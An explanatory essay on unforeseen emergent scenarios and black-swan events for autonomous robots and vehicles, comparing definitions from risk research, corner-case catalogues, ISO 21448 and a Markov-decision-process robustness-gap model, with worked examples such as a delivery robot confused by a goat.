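# Unforeseen Emergent Scenarios as Black-Swan Events for Autonomous Systems

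## What an unforeseen emergent scenario is

An unforeseen emergent scenario is a situation that the designers of an autonomous system did not expect and in which the system must still make the right decision. Some are small and harmless. In Los Angeles, a sidewalk delivery robot from Serve Robotics froze in front of a pet baby goat. The robot could identify a human pedestrian, but its training data had not prepared it for a goat. MJ Burk Chun, who co-founded the company, told this story at a business conference, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares*. Burk Chun called this a "long tail problem", after the thin end of a statistical distribution, which contains many kinds of rare events.

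Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, of the University of Southampton, introduced the term "unforeseen emergent scenario" in *AIC-Based Unforeseen Emergent Scenarios (Black Swan Events) Discovery Method* (2024), with "black swan event" as a synonym. They base their method for finding such scenarios on three kinds of relation between systems: appreciation, influence and control (AIC).

### From camera image to action

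An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its actions without a person directing each one. Robotaxis, delivery robots and many drones are examples. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) divide this work into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors record the surroundings, and software uses these recordings to locate and label objects. Together, the sensors and this software form the perception system. A planner then predicts how things may develop and picks a course, which low-level controllers carry out. The planner can only steer around what the perception system has reported, so both later stages depend on perception.

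Developers train a model to recognise pedestrians from examples rather than writing a rule. They collect many images, label what each one shows, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches the labels. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the training set as a list of pairs (x, y), an input and its correct label, drawn from a distribution P_train. Learning means fitting a function f that assigns a y to any x. With good engineering, the function also works on new inputs, provided they come from the same distribution. Hodge and colleagues call this condition the closed-world assumption, and it does not hold on a city street.

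Learned models also pick up shortcuts. Sinha and colleagues imagine a household robot that recognises cooking items partly by the kitchen behind them, so it makes mistakes when it sees a pan on a sofa. A classifier with a fixed list of labels divides its confidence among those labels whatever the camera shows, and it often gives unfamiliar inputs a wrong label with a high score. The software might label a goat as a dog, or it might detect no object at all. Lichtenberg gives no technical detail about which happened in Los Angeles.

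Designers specify in advance the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which the system is supposed to function. In *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas*, Yang, Di and colleagues describe it under six headings from the American road-safety regulator: physical infrastructure, operational constraints such as speed limits, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions, and zones. Engineers derive safety requirements from this description and gather training data to match it. Hodge and colleagues warn that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside the domain. The goat fits this scheme awkwardly, because a domain description for a sidewalk robot might well mention kerbs, crossings, rain and dogs on leads, but would be unlikely to either include or exclude goats.

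### The 2024 definition

Al-Shareefy and colleagues define an unforeseen emergent scenario as "a less expected situation that may occur in the real world" in which an autonomous system should make the right decisions. Their main example is a delivery robot that rolled through a Los Angeles crime scene after a cameraman lifted the police tape for it. They also mention face recognition datasets that left out people in pandemic masks.

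"Unforeseen" here means unforeseen by the architect, the engineer who designs the system as a whole. Whether an event qualifies therefore depends on what a particular person or team had thought of by a particular date. Serve's developers presumably did not expect a goat until their robot met one. If another robot met a goat a week later, the event would be foreseen, even if nobody had changed the software yet.

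"Less expected" is weaker than "unforeseen", but the paper uses the two as equivalents. A designer who had thought of goats and put the chance of meeting one at one in ten million would find a goat less expected, but not unforeseen. The looser wording therefore includes events that somebody identified and then dismissed. Avoiding that mistake requires better estimates, whereas anticipating unforeseen events requires more imagination.

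In systems science, a property is "emergent" when it arises from the interaction of parts and belongs to none of them alone. The crime scene fits this definition well, since it is described as an unintended relationship that formed between the robot and the cameraman while each went about separate business. *An AIC-based approach for articulating unpredictable problems in open complex environments* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes the same incident as an "emergent unintended relationship" but does not yet use the terms "unforeseen emergent scenario" or "black swan". The goat fits badly because it was one new object on a sidewalk and very little emerged from its presence. Masks are also a doubtful fit, at least if one considers only the covered face and not the epidemic that led people to cover it. The word "emergent" seems to describe the crime scene, the best of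 the examples, better than it describes the whole class.

The definition also requires a right decision but gives no test for what makes a decision right. Stopping is at least safe in front of a goat, but it isn't safe everywhere. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes robotaxis in San Francisco that immobilised themselves to avoid a crash and so got in the way of emergency crews.

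The definition of an unforeseen emergent scenario does not require harm, so the name "black swan" does not always fit. In risk research, a black swan is roughly an event with serious consequences that surprises someone, given what they knew, and that looks explicable afterwards. The example of the goat and the late lunch is not a black swan because its consequences are minor.

Al-Shareefy and colleagues cite a NASA conference paper for the name, Kalia, Menzel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Systems Engineering, Safety, Reliability and Risk Management*. Its abstract is about how very large missions go wrong, in the worst case with loss of life, and does not cover autonomous machines. The managers and engineers on such missions have years to make decisions, whereas a robot at a police cordon has seconds. Kalia and colleagues list decision errors, overconfidence, and cultural and human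 factors, and they warn of "drifting into failure", an organisation's slow slide towards an accident. They draw their lessons from the James Webb Space Telescope, NASA's human space flight programme and industry.

Al-Shareefy and colleagues adopt the name with a citation but do not argue for a connection between the two ideas. They could be connected, since a design team that is overconfident about its list of expected situations could plausibly miss one. In that sense, the robot's trouble on the street would begin with a human error in design.

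### The quarrel over "edge case"

Al-Shareefy and colleagues wanted a new term because they object to "edge case", the common engineering term for a situation that is hard to expect. In ordinary software, the phrase has an exact meaning. If a form accepts ages from 0 to 120, the edge cases are 0 and 120, and a careful tester also tries −1 and 121. They argue that images have no such limits, because nobody can specify the maximum or minimum picture of a human being.

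They are right that what a picture shows has no scale, but their claim is too broad, because a digital image does have numerical limits. In the common format, each colour value of a pixel runs from 0 to 255, and a frame bleached white by low sun is near the top of that range. Rain, darkness and speed also have extremes. But no quantity increases steadily from dog to goat, so a tester cannot find the goat by testing extreme values.

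The paper they cite for "edge case" doesn't use the phrase in the way they criticise either. In *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) define an edge case as an "unknown-unsafe scenario" that is difficult to predict with conventional test cases. In their experiment, a simulated car approached a pedestrian crossing while a learning algorithm varied the pedestrian's speed between 0 and 10 metres a second, earning a reward whenever the car came closer than a calculated safe distance. The dangerous sequences of speeds could lie anywhere between those limits.

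Roboticists often use "edge case" even more loosely. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, uses it for things that software developers and simulators have not yet modelled, and adds that millions of things can and will go wrong. His usage has nothing to do with limits, but people in the field understand it.

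Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, surveyed the research and found it hard to extract a single definition. One definition they report, from the safety engineer Philip Koopman and colleagues, is based on frequency. It describes an edge case as a situation that a vehicle meets only occasionally, but that will occur often enough across a full fleet (many copies of one system running the same software) to be a problem, and that the design requirements have not captured. Vater and colleagues, whom the survey also follows, define edge cases by their parameter values. An edge case has one parameter at its extreme, such as exceptionally poor visibility, while a corner case combines values that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking. Rahmani and colleagues observe that the literature often uses the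 two terms interchangeably.

Koopman's definition of an edge case comes close to Al-Shareefy and colleagues' 2024 definition of an unforeseen emergent scenario, but the two differ on recurrence. An edge case in Koopman's sense will happen again somewhere in the fleet, which is why it deserves a designer's time. The 2024 definition covers incidents that may never happen again, such as a cameraman lifting police tape for a robot. This difference is a better reason for a separate term than the point about maximum and minimum inputs.

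### Out-of-distribution inputs

In machine learning, an out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which developers trained the model, regardless of what the designer expected. Formally, the inputs during use come from a distribution P_test that differs from the training distribution P_train. Researchers have not settled how different the two must be, and Sinha and colleagues write that the field has no generally agreed precise definition of the term.

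Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish several kinds of gap. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for the European market. A rare European sign is within the domain, but the model may not learn it because so few training images contain it. A model can also miss a sign because its developers tuned the training for the best overall score at the expense of recognising that sign.

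None of this has to surprise anyone. The designers of the European car know that China has traffic signs. But a situation can also surprise a system's designers even when every camera frame looks ordinary, such as a street with some people and a strip of yellow tape going up. Software that flags strange inputs would have a fair chance of catching the goat but probably a poor chance of catching the tape.

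### Catalogues of corner cases

Researchers on automated driving have tried to get ahead of surprises by cataloguing them. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, sort corner cases into five levels according to how hard they are, in theory, to detect:

- **Pixel:** faults in the image itself, such as dead pixels or glare at the end of a tunnel.
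- **Domain:** a change in the general surroundings, such as heavy snow, or traffic that keeps to the left.
- **Object:** a thing the training data did not contain.
- **Scene:** familiar things in odd places or numbers, such as a fallen tree on the road or a street full of demonstrators.
- **Scenario:** a pattern that unfolds over time, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked trailer.

One of their object-level examples, published in 2021, is a bear in the middle of a residential street. The goat belongs in the same category. The general idea of an unexpected animal in the way was therefore in print four years before Lichtenberg's article, whether or not Serve's developers had considered it.

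Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, think such catalogues are wrongly based on situations that human drivers find difficult, which may have little to do with what a given model has learned. One earlier catalogue counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the BMW and Daimler cars that can drive themselves under limited conditions do so only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues therefore define a corner case by the training data alone. A new observation x with label y is a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0 under the training distribution. They call the case semantic if the label is missing from the training data and only part of the image looks strange, as with a goat. They call it covariate if the labels are familiar but the image as a whole is improbable, as with fog for a model trained in clear weather.

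Taken literally, the formula would count nearly every photograph as a corner case, because no two match exactly. In practice, the authors have to estimate how close an image is to the training examples, or how uncertain the model is about each pixel. They accept the odd consequence that a corner case stops being one once developers add it to the training set. They also concede that the definition does not cover everything. For example, a driver slows down beside parked cars because a child who is not visible in any single image might run out.

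### The unknown hazardous area of ISO 21448

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448:2022, or SOTIF) covers dangers that arise when no part of the vehicle has broken but its specification or technology is inadequate for the situation. Safety engineers who follow the standard sort relevant scenarios into four areas. As Yang and colleagues explain, Areas 1 and 2 contain the known scenarios, and Areas 2 and 3 contain the hazardous ones. Area 3 therefore holds the unknown scenarios that would make the vehicle behave dangerously, and Area 4 holds the unknown scenarios that would not.

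The work is to empty Area 3 and then Area 2. Identifying a hazard moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and mitigating it moves it to Area 1, as *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains. That paper describes the 2019 edition of the standard, which used "unsafe" where the current text uses "hazardous". Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann caution in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) that the size of an area in the standard's diagram represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A single scenario that is both common and deadly can carry more risk than a thousand trivial ones.

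Area 3 is the closest official category to the unforeseen emergent scenario, but the two are not the same. The goat scenario would belong in Area 4 if the stationary robot endangered nobody, although strictly the standard doesn't apply to a sidewalk robot because it covers series-production road vehicles. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs from outside the training distribution as an example of the unknown unsafe. This is a fair example but would be too narrow as a definition, since familiar inputs can combine into an unfamiliar situation.

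Engineers cannot inspect Area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, so they must use statistical testing to argue that the remaining risk is low enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the SOTIF standard suggests for evaluating it. Koopman and Widen say this approach assumes that developers can write a complete enough specification before they put the vehicle on the road.

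### Why some situations will always go unpredicted

Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, hold that no amount of preparation will cover everything, and they give five reasons.

People keep inventing things, so a robot will meet objects that did not exist when it was designed, and its owner may never install the update that deals with them. Electric scooters, which Rahmani and colleagues mention, were once such objects.

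To save time and money, developers deliberately ignore some unlikely events and rely on something else to handle them, such as a helpful person nearby.

Successful systems spread to places their developers do not know. In a small-scale example, Burk Chun said the cautious routing Serve had tuned for fast, busy intersections in Los Angeles did not translate well to Miami Beach, where drivers cruise.

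The number of possible combinations of conditions grows exponentially as conditions are added. Thirty yes-or-no conditions already make more than a billion combinations, and no testing tool can check them all.

Finally, attackers such as criminals and hackers look for weaknesses that the developers did not prepare for. ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats.

These reasons differ in strength. The one about combinations is arithmetic, although a great many of the billion combinations will be harmless or call for the same response. Inventors and attackers are beyond a designer's control. Expansion is partly a choice, and a company that studied each new city before launching there would meet fewer surprises. Together, the reasons make a convincing case that some situations will always go unpredicted, but they don't show how many there are or how dangerous they are. ISO 21448 only requires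 that the risk from them be low enough, so a vehicle could meet the standard even if Marron and colleagues are right.

The reason about cost differs from the others, because developers who considered an event and dropped it did not fail to foresee it. It still fits because Marron and colleagues define the unexpected relative to the machine. In their formal definition, an object, event or state is unexpected for a system if the system has no representation of the concept to which the thing belongs, or if it has one but cannot connect the thing to it at run time. A robot with no category for animals would fail on the goat because it lacks the concept. A robot with that category might also fail if its training images showed only dogs and cats and the goat resembled neither closely enough. The goat is unexpected for both robots, even if a designer once brought up goats in a meeting. Under the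 2024 definition, which is based on what the architect foresaw, that meeting would have made the goat a foreseen event.

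## When a surprise counts as a black swan

The goat in Los Angeles falls short of a black swan mainly because it led to no serious harm. Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, popularized the term with his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, by Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, quotes his three defining attributes. A black swan lies "outside of the realm of regular expectations", because nothing in the past convincingly pointed to it. It has an extreme impact, and after it happens, people come up with explanations that make it look predictable.

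The name comes from a bird that Europeans thought impossible. The Roman poet Juvenal compared something very rare to a black swan, and the belief lasted until 1697, when the Dutch explorer Willem de Vlamingh found black swans in Western Australia. The people who lived there already knew the birds and, as Ale, Hartford and Slater (2020) remark in *Dragons, black swans and decisions*, were surprised instead by the arrival of tall white humans.

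Taleb's wording is vague. He does not appear to define "realm of regular expectations", as Faulkner and colleagues note, and he sets no threshold for "extreme". The hindsight attribute excludes very little, since investigators can explain almost any accident after studying it. Impact and hindsight also apply only after the fact, so engineers can list candidates in advance, but an event does not qualify as a black swan until it has happened. Most of the later argument has been about who has to be surprised and how firmly they must have ruled out the event.

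### Aven's three types

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, defines a black swan as "a surprising extreme event relative to one's knowledge/beliefs" in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (2015). Whether an event counts therefore depends on what a person knows or believes. Aven distinguishes three types. An unknown unknown is an event that nobody had thought of, such as the appearance of a new kind of virus. An unknown known is an event that others knew about but the people assessing the risk had left out. The third type is an event that the assessors identified but dismissed as too improbable to matter.

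The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a guide for the offshore industry to which Aven contributed, explains the types using a container of water that people drink from every day. One day John drinks from it and the liquid turns out to be poisonous. He had never considered this possibility, but many other people know it can happen, so for John it is an unknown known. If he had made a careful assessment, listed poisoning as a risk and dismissed it as too unlikely, the poisoning would instead be an event judged negligible.

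In another version, analysts list several poisonous liquids that could get into the container and rule out one of them on physical grounds. The real conditions differ from the ones they assumed, and that liquid gets in. The association also counts this as an event judged negligible, although the analysts had called it impossible rather than improbable. If they had missed the liquid because they knew too little about a subject that other specialists knew well, it would be an unknown known. It would be an unknown unknown only if no toxicologist anywhere had recognised the liquid as a poison. John drinks poison in every version, so the type depends only on what people knew beforehand.

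Aven separates the types because they call for different measures. An unknown known is the easiest to remedy, by asking people who may already know about it. In an example from bridge building, Ale and colleagues write that until the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, it had never occurred to engineers that wind could make a bridge flutter until it fell. In 1996 the authorities in Rotterdam had to close the new Erasmus Bridge shortly after it opened, for work to counter the same effect. The mechanism was an unknown known by then, rather than the unknown unknown it had been in 1940, because there was more than fifty years of literature on it.

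Asking others does not help when everyone shares the mistake. Until about 1960, according to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, experts accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this view, but they used too little gas. Later trials with larger volumes showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode outdoors. Because people had considered the event and wrongly ruled it out, it fits best among the events judged negligible, even though a whole field made that judgment. A trial with a handful of robots over a few weeks could similarly mislead a company if the danger appears only on a larger scale.

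Unknown unknowns offer nothing specific to look up or test. In the US Federal Reserve paper *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, Barth and Schreft (2025) use "black swan" only for this type. They separate knowable events from unknowable ones and conclude that nobody can prevent new black swans, so regulators should make the financial system resilient to crises of any kind. Ale and colleagues also call unknown unknowns the real black swans.

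Ale and colleagues have a moral reason for wanting a narrow definition. They complain that managers of large companies increasingly call accidents black swans, which gives an excuse to people who did not want to spend money on safety beforehand or take the blame afterwards. Their main example is the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers as widely recognised to be the most significant black swan in finance, because investors' view of the bank collapsed within 72 hours without any precursor. Ale and colleagues reject this kind of account, arguing that the crisis was entirely predictable because banks had deliberately sold mortgages to people who could not repay them.

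Aven's scheme can accommodate both descriptions. The collapse surprised many investors, but other people had the knowledge to see it coming, so it was an unknown known for those investors. The type identifies only who lacked which knowledge, so it does not excuse anybody. Blame depends on how easily they could have obtained that knowledge, and John could have done so very easily. The narrow definition also has a practical drawback for autonomous systems. Somebody has usually seen the kind of thing that confuses a robot, so hardly any robot accident would qualify as a black swan, and the term would not help distinguish one accident from another. Aven's wider definition is more useful, as long as one always states the type.

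### Combinations and perfect storms

Serious accidents often combine events that are individually unsurprising. Any risk analysis for a drilling rig would obviously include a blowout. In the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association explains, the crew misjudged the results of a pressure test and did not notice fluid entering the well, although the log data showed it. The system for diverting gas could not cope, and the ram that should have cut the pipe and sealed the well failed. This combination was unforeseen. Ale and colleagues similarly describe the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife as a combination of a diversion to a small airfield, crews with very unequal experience, controllers with limited English and a take-off in poor visibility, each of which the aviation industry regarded as normal.

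Analysts tend to dismiss combinations of failures as absurdly rare because they multiply the individual probabilities, which can understate the risk when the failures share a cause. Suppose, for illustration, that four safeguards each fail in one operation out of 100. If the failures are independent, all four coincide once in 100 million operations, and an analyst would probably disregard the combination. But if the crew is exhausted in one operation out of 1,000, and each safeguard then has an independent 50% chance of failing, all four fail together in a sixteenth of those operations, or about once in 16,000 operations overall. Each safeguard's overall failure rate can still be one in 100, but the estimate for the combination was too low by a factor of more than 6,000.

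A rare combination is not always a black swan. The association contrasts black swans with the "perfect storm", a phrase it takes from the film in which a storm from the United States, a cold front from the north and the remains of a tropical storm meet over the Atlantic. All three occur regularly, and meteorologists understand them. They can calculate how often waves will reach a given height, and engineers design offshore platforms accordingly. The engineers accept a very low, well-known probability that a wave will one day be too high.

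A perfect storm resembles an event judged negligible in that both get a tiny probability, but the probability of a perfect storm rests on stronger knowledge. The association writes P(A | K) for the probability of an event A given the background knowledge K, and illustrates the point with two coins. Someone who tosses an ordinary coin gives heads a probability of 0.5, based on symmetry and long experience. Someone who tosses a coin they may not inspect will probably also say 0.5, but with almost nothing in K. K contains good statistics and well-tested theory for a perfect storm, but may be one analyst's opinion for an event judged negligible.

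For a sidewalk robot, heavy rain is close to a perfect storm in this sense. Weather services have measured rainfall for decades, and a company can use their records to estimate how many hours a year the rain will exceed what its robot's sensors tolerate. Nobody keeps comparable records of how often bystanders lift police tape to let a robot through. An engineer could assign both events the same probability, but only the estimate for rain would deserve much trust.

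Ale and colleagues warn that many real quantities, including where crashed aircraft come down relative to their intended flight path, have extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts. Even with good statistics, an analyst who assumes a bell curve may mistake a black swan for a perfect storm. Whether an event is a surprise also depends on the person. In the film, the captain decides to ride out the weather without foreseeing how strong it will be, so it surprises him regardless of what a forecaster could have calculated.

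### The possibilities a person had entertained

Faulkner and colleagues try to make Taleb's "regular expectations" precise. They start from an unknown, a gap in a person's knowledge, such as the result of the next spin of a roulette wheel. Each result that anyone in the community might propose is a "hypothetical value" of this unknown. They then ask whether each value can really occur, whether the person has consciously imagined it, and whether the person regards it as possible, meaning that the person knows of no insurmountable barrier to it.

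A person's "subjective space of possibilities" consists of the values they have imagined and regard as possible. An event has Taleb's first attribute exactly when it was genuinely possible but lay outside that space beforehand, because the person had either never imagined it or wrongly ruled it out.

Roulette gives an example of each. A European wheel has the numbers 1 to 36 and a single zero, while an American wheel also has a double zero, 00. A gambler who has only heard of the European game plays at an American wheel, and 00 comes up. She had never imagined this result. Another gambler knows both games but is convinced that the American wheel in front of him is European, so he has imagined 00 and ruled it out. Europeans made the same kind of mistake about swans, since they had the idea of a black swan but thought it was impossible. If someone tells the second gambler that the wheel is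 American before 00 comes up, 00 enters his space of possibilities, and its appearance no longer meets the condition.

Faulkner and colleagues call a gap in knowledge an "unknown unknown" if one individual is unaware of it, whereas Aven reserves the term for events unknown to everyone. Casino staff in Las Vegas know about the 00 pocket in roulette, so in Aven's terms it is an unknown known for the woman who had heard only of the European game.

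Faulkner and colleagues set a stricter condition than Aven's category of events judged to have negligible probability. Suppose a third gambler allows one chance in a thousand that the wheel is American. She gives 00 a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/38, or one in 38,000, and decides to ignore it. Because she has not ruled 00 out, it is inside her space of possibilities, and its appearance cannot be a black swan for Faulkner and colleagues. It can be one for Aven, because the gambler judged its probability negligible and did not believe it would occur.

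Al-Shareefy and colleagues describe an unforeseen emergent scenario as a "less expected" situation, which is weaker than both. A fourth gambler knows the wheel is American and correctly gives 00 a 1 in 38 chance, but still expects it less than red, which has an 18 in 38 chance. Suppose each gambler has promised to give away their house if 00 comes up, so the harm is serious in every case.

| What the gambler thought beforehand | Black swan for Faulkner and colleagues? | Black swan for Aven? | "Less expected"? |
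|---|---|---|---|
| Had never heard of 00 | Yes | Yes, an unknown known | Yes |
| Knew of 00 but was sure the wheel was European | Yes | Yes, an event judged negligible | Yes |
| Gave 00 one chance in 38,000 and ignored it | No | Yes, an event judged negligible | Yes |
| Gave 00 one chance in 38 | No | No | Yes |

Take away the houses and the 2024 definition still applies in every row, since it does not ask for harm.

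The distinction between "impossible" and "one in 38,000, so ignore it" seems too fine for judging accidents. In a risk assessment, engineers usually give a very unlikely event a tiny probability rather than call it impossible, but they then make no preparations for it, just as if it were impossible. Aven's broader type fits this practice better.

Ale and colleagues use an example from nuclear power to show a different reason for keeping the distinction. It is physically impossible for a nuclear power plant to explode like a nuclear bomb, but analysts gave the event a probability of one in a billion in case the scientists were wrong. As the plants became safer in other respects, this impossible event began to dominate the calculated risk. Safety engineers therefore have to rule some events out, but it is difficult to find reasons as good as the ones in physics.

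### One robot's surprise and a fleet's routine

How surprising an event is depends also on how many machines one is watching. Assume that some harmful event happens on one trip in a million, and that a company's robots make 20,000 trips a day. That comes to 7.3 million trips a year, and the company should expect

0.000001 × 20,000 × 365 = 7.3 events a year.

If 1,000 robots share the work equally, each makes 7,300 trips a year and would encounter the event about once every 137 years. Someone who follows a single robot could reasonably be surprised by it, but the head of operations sees the whole fleet and should have a procedure ready.

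The average of 7.3 events a year requires only that the chance per trip is one in a million on average. Predicting any particular year also requires the trips to be independent, meaning that an event on one trip does not change the chance of an event on another. If they are independent, the chance of a year without the event is e^(−7.3), or about 1 in 1,500. Copies of one program running in one city can easily violate this assumption, because a faulty software update or a street festival could affect hundreds of robots on the same day. There might then be 73 events in one year and none in the following nine, with the same long-run average.

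*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a framework for arguing that advanced AI systems are safe, separates correlated failures from uncorrelated ones for this reason. In its example, a brake cable snaps so rarely that none breaks in testing, although some cable will break once the manufacturer has sold many cars. If the cables fail independently, designers can protect the driver by giving each wheel its own brake system. Separate brakes help much less against a single cause that disables them all at once. Testing is equally unlikely to reveal the rare event in the robot fleet, because a trial of 100,000 trips has a 90% chance of finishing without it.

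Clymer and colleagues define a black swan as "a rare but catastrophic failure". This definition doesn't mention expectations, so a snapped cable would qualify even if the engineers had correctly predicted how many cables would snap. Under Aven's definition, a failure whose frequency is so well predicted is closer to a perfect storm.

The same multiplication appears in work on older industries. According to the Norwegian guide, an event with an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 on one offshore installation has an annual probability of about 1 in 100 across a hundred installations. For air travel, Ale and colleagues cite a 1 in 5 million chance that a given flight will not arrive, and 37 million flights a year. They calculate an average of nine crashes a year, although their figures give about 7.4. They write that when the probabilities are that small and prevention is expensive, decision-makers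 are tempted to believe that the event will not happen to them.

The association concludes that a major accident can surprise the people on an installation without being a black swan for the oil industry. Based on a realistic analysis, the industry may expect such an accident somewhere within ten years. That forecast doesn't specify where or how the accident will happen, so it still surprises the people on the installation where it occurs, who had worked to prevent it and had good reasons to think they would succeed.

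Ale and colleagues go further and write that any event with a frequency above zero will eventually happen. The association rejects this kind of fatalism, arguing that no physical law makes an accident occur every so many years. Ale and colleagues are right about a fleet that operates the same way forever. But real fleets change, and a company that repairs the fault after the first of its 7.3 expected events may never see a second.

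Multiplying an event's probability per trip by the number of trips requires knowing that probability, and nobody knows it for an event that nobody has thought of. A company can ask its engineers to do the multiplication before they dismiss a known event as negligible. For unknown unknowns, it can only count past surprises of every kind to estimate roughly how often its staff will be surprised, which doesn't tell it what the surprises will be.

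### A good plan in the wrong model

Engineers who want to calculate with surprises need a definition in the terms that planning software uses. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, offer one based on the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task in which choices have consequences over several steps. It has these parts:

- a set of states S, the situations that can arise;
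- a set of actions A;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), which gives the benefit of an action in a state, or its cost if the number is negative;
- a horizon T, the number of steps, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π is a rule that selects an action in each state, and its value V(π) is the total reward it yields on average.

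Jin and Lee then set two such processes side by side. M is the real world, and M† is the world as the system or its developers perceive it. The states and actions are the same in both, but M† may contain wrong probabilities and wrong rewards. The system follows π†, the best policy in M†, although the best policy in reality is π*. The "robustness gap" is the value lost as a result, with both policies valued in the real world:

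Δ = V_M(π*) − V_M(π†).

One definition of a black swan event is a large gap between a plan's value in the perceived model, where the plan looks optimal or nearly so, and its value in reality.

In an example with assumed figures, a delivery robot at a street corner can cross for a reward of 10 or take a detour for a reward of 8. In 1% of cases, there is a police cordon on the far side, and driving into it gives a reward of −1,000 instead of 10. The developers overlooked cordons, so their probability in M† is zero. Later rewards count in full (γ = 1).

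- Value of crossing in the model: 1 × 10 = 10.
- Value of crossing in reality: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = 9.9 − 10 = −0.1.
- Value of the detour in both: 8.

The software chooses to cross because 10 is more than 8. The detour is actually better, by 8 − (−0.1) = 8.1.

Jin and Lee also prove a lower bound on the gap, and the gap in the example equals it. The model overrates crossing by 10.1, the difference between 10 and −0.1. The bound is this overestimate minus the 2 points by which the model rates crossing above the detour, and minus any error in the model's value for the detour, which is zero here. This again gives 8.1. The gap is therefore positive whenever the software overrates its highest-ranked plan by more than the other two quantities combined. An engineer who wants to reduce the gap should first look for what the model has left out of the plan that the software ranks highest.

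The developers could also have misjudged the cost. Suppose they had known the correct probability of 1% but thought that disturbing a cordon cost only 50. Crossing would then have seemed worth 9.9 − 0.5 = 9.4, and the robot would still have crossed. Any estimate below 190 has the same effect. Jin and Lee include both errors by describing black swans as catastrophes to which the current model assigns a near-zero probability or too small a cost. Under the second description, people may have foreseen the event and misjudged only how bad it would be.

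### What the mathematics leaves out

Jin and Lee take the idea of a distorted model from the 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues, who argue that black swans can arise even in an unchanging world if people misperceive how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Most work on the subject, they write, attributes black swans to a changing environment. The cordon fits their hypothesis well, since its probability is 1% throughout and only the model is wrong. A sudden change in how people dress, which can make software trained on older photographs fail, would fit the conventional account better.

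The formal definition in the 2024 paper is narrower than the later one by Jin and Lee. A black swan is a state-action pair whose true probability is above zero but below some small limit, while the person perceives it as zero. Its true reward must also be worse than the perceived reward by more than a large constant. Perceiving a probability of zero corresponds to ruling something out in the sense of Faulkner and colleagues. Lee and colleagues likewise add unimagined states to the model with a probability of zero, so these states never influence a decision.

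In one of the paper's own examples, people give a rare loss too much weight, whereas a black swan requires them to give it none. A person faces a 1% risk of losing 1,000 and can buy insurance for 15. The expected loss without insurance is only 10, yet most people would pay, according to the psychological theory that the paper builds on. Misperception can evidently make people too cautious as well as too bold, so the insurance example is no evidence that they will overlook a cordon.

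Lee and colleagues prove that the mistake cannot occur in settings with a single step or only two states. Their proof assumes that distortion never makes the higher of two rewards look like the lower. In a one-step version of the street corner, crossing would have the reward −0.1 and the detour 8, so no such distortion could make crossing look better. The example needs an uncertain outcome between the choice and the reward, so it has two steps (choosing a route, then collecting the reward there) and four states (the corner, the clear far side, the cordon and the detour).

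Jin and Lee show that in any setting with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a distorted model whose best plan fails catastrophically. This means that a disastrous misperception is possible in every such setting, but not that any given team of developers has it. That result is weaker than their conclusion that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. They add that researchers disagree about extreme risks, so at least some must be wrong, and that attackers keep finding routes nobody had considered. Both points are reasons to expect surprises across the field, but they are weak evidence about any particular robot.

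A more worrying result in the 2024 paper is that longer records do not close the gap between the world as a system perceives it and the real world. The system's estimates converge, but on the perceived world. For example, a robot whose perception system does not register police tape would log every cordon as clear pavement. After a million trips, it would conclude with great statistical confidence that cordons do not exist. More driving helps only if somebody outside the system, such as a police officer, reports what the sensors missed.

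The robustness gap also differs from an ordinary notion of a black swan because it measures a plan rather than an event. In the example, the gap is 8.1 on every crossing, including the 99% on which nothing goes wrong. A large gap can also come from a frequent loss, which soon stops being a surprise. For example, if the map still shows a bridge that the city has demolished, the robot will plan badly every day.

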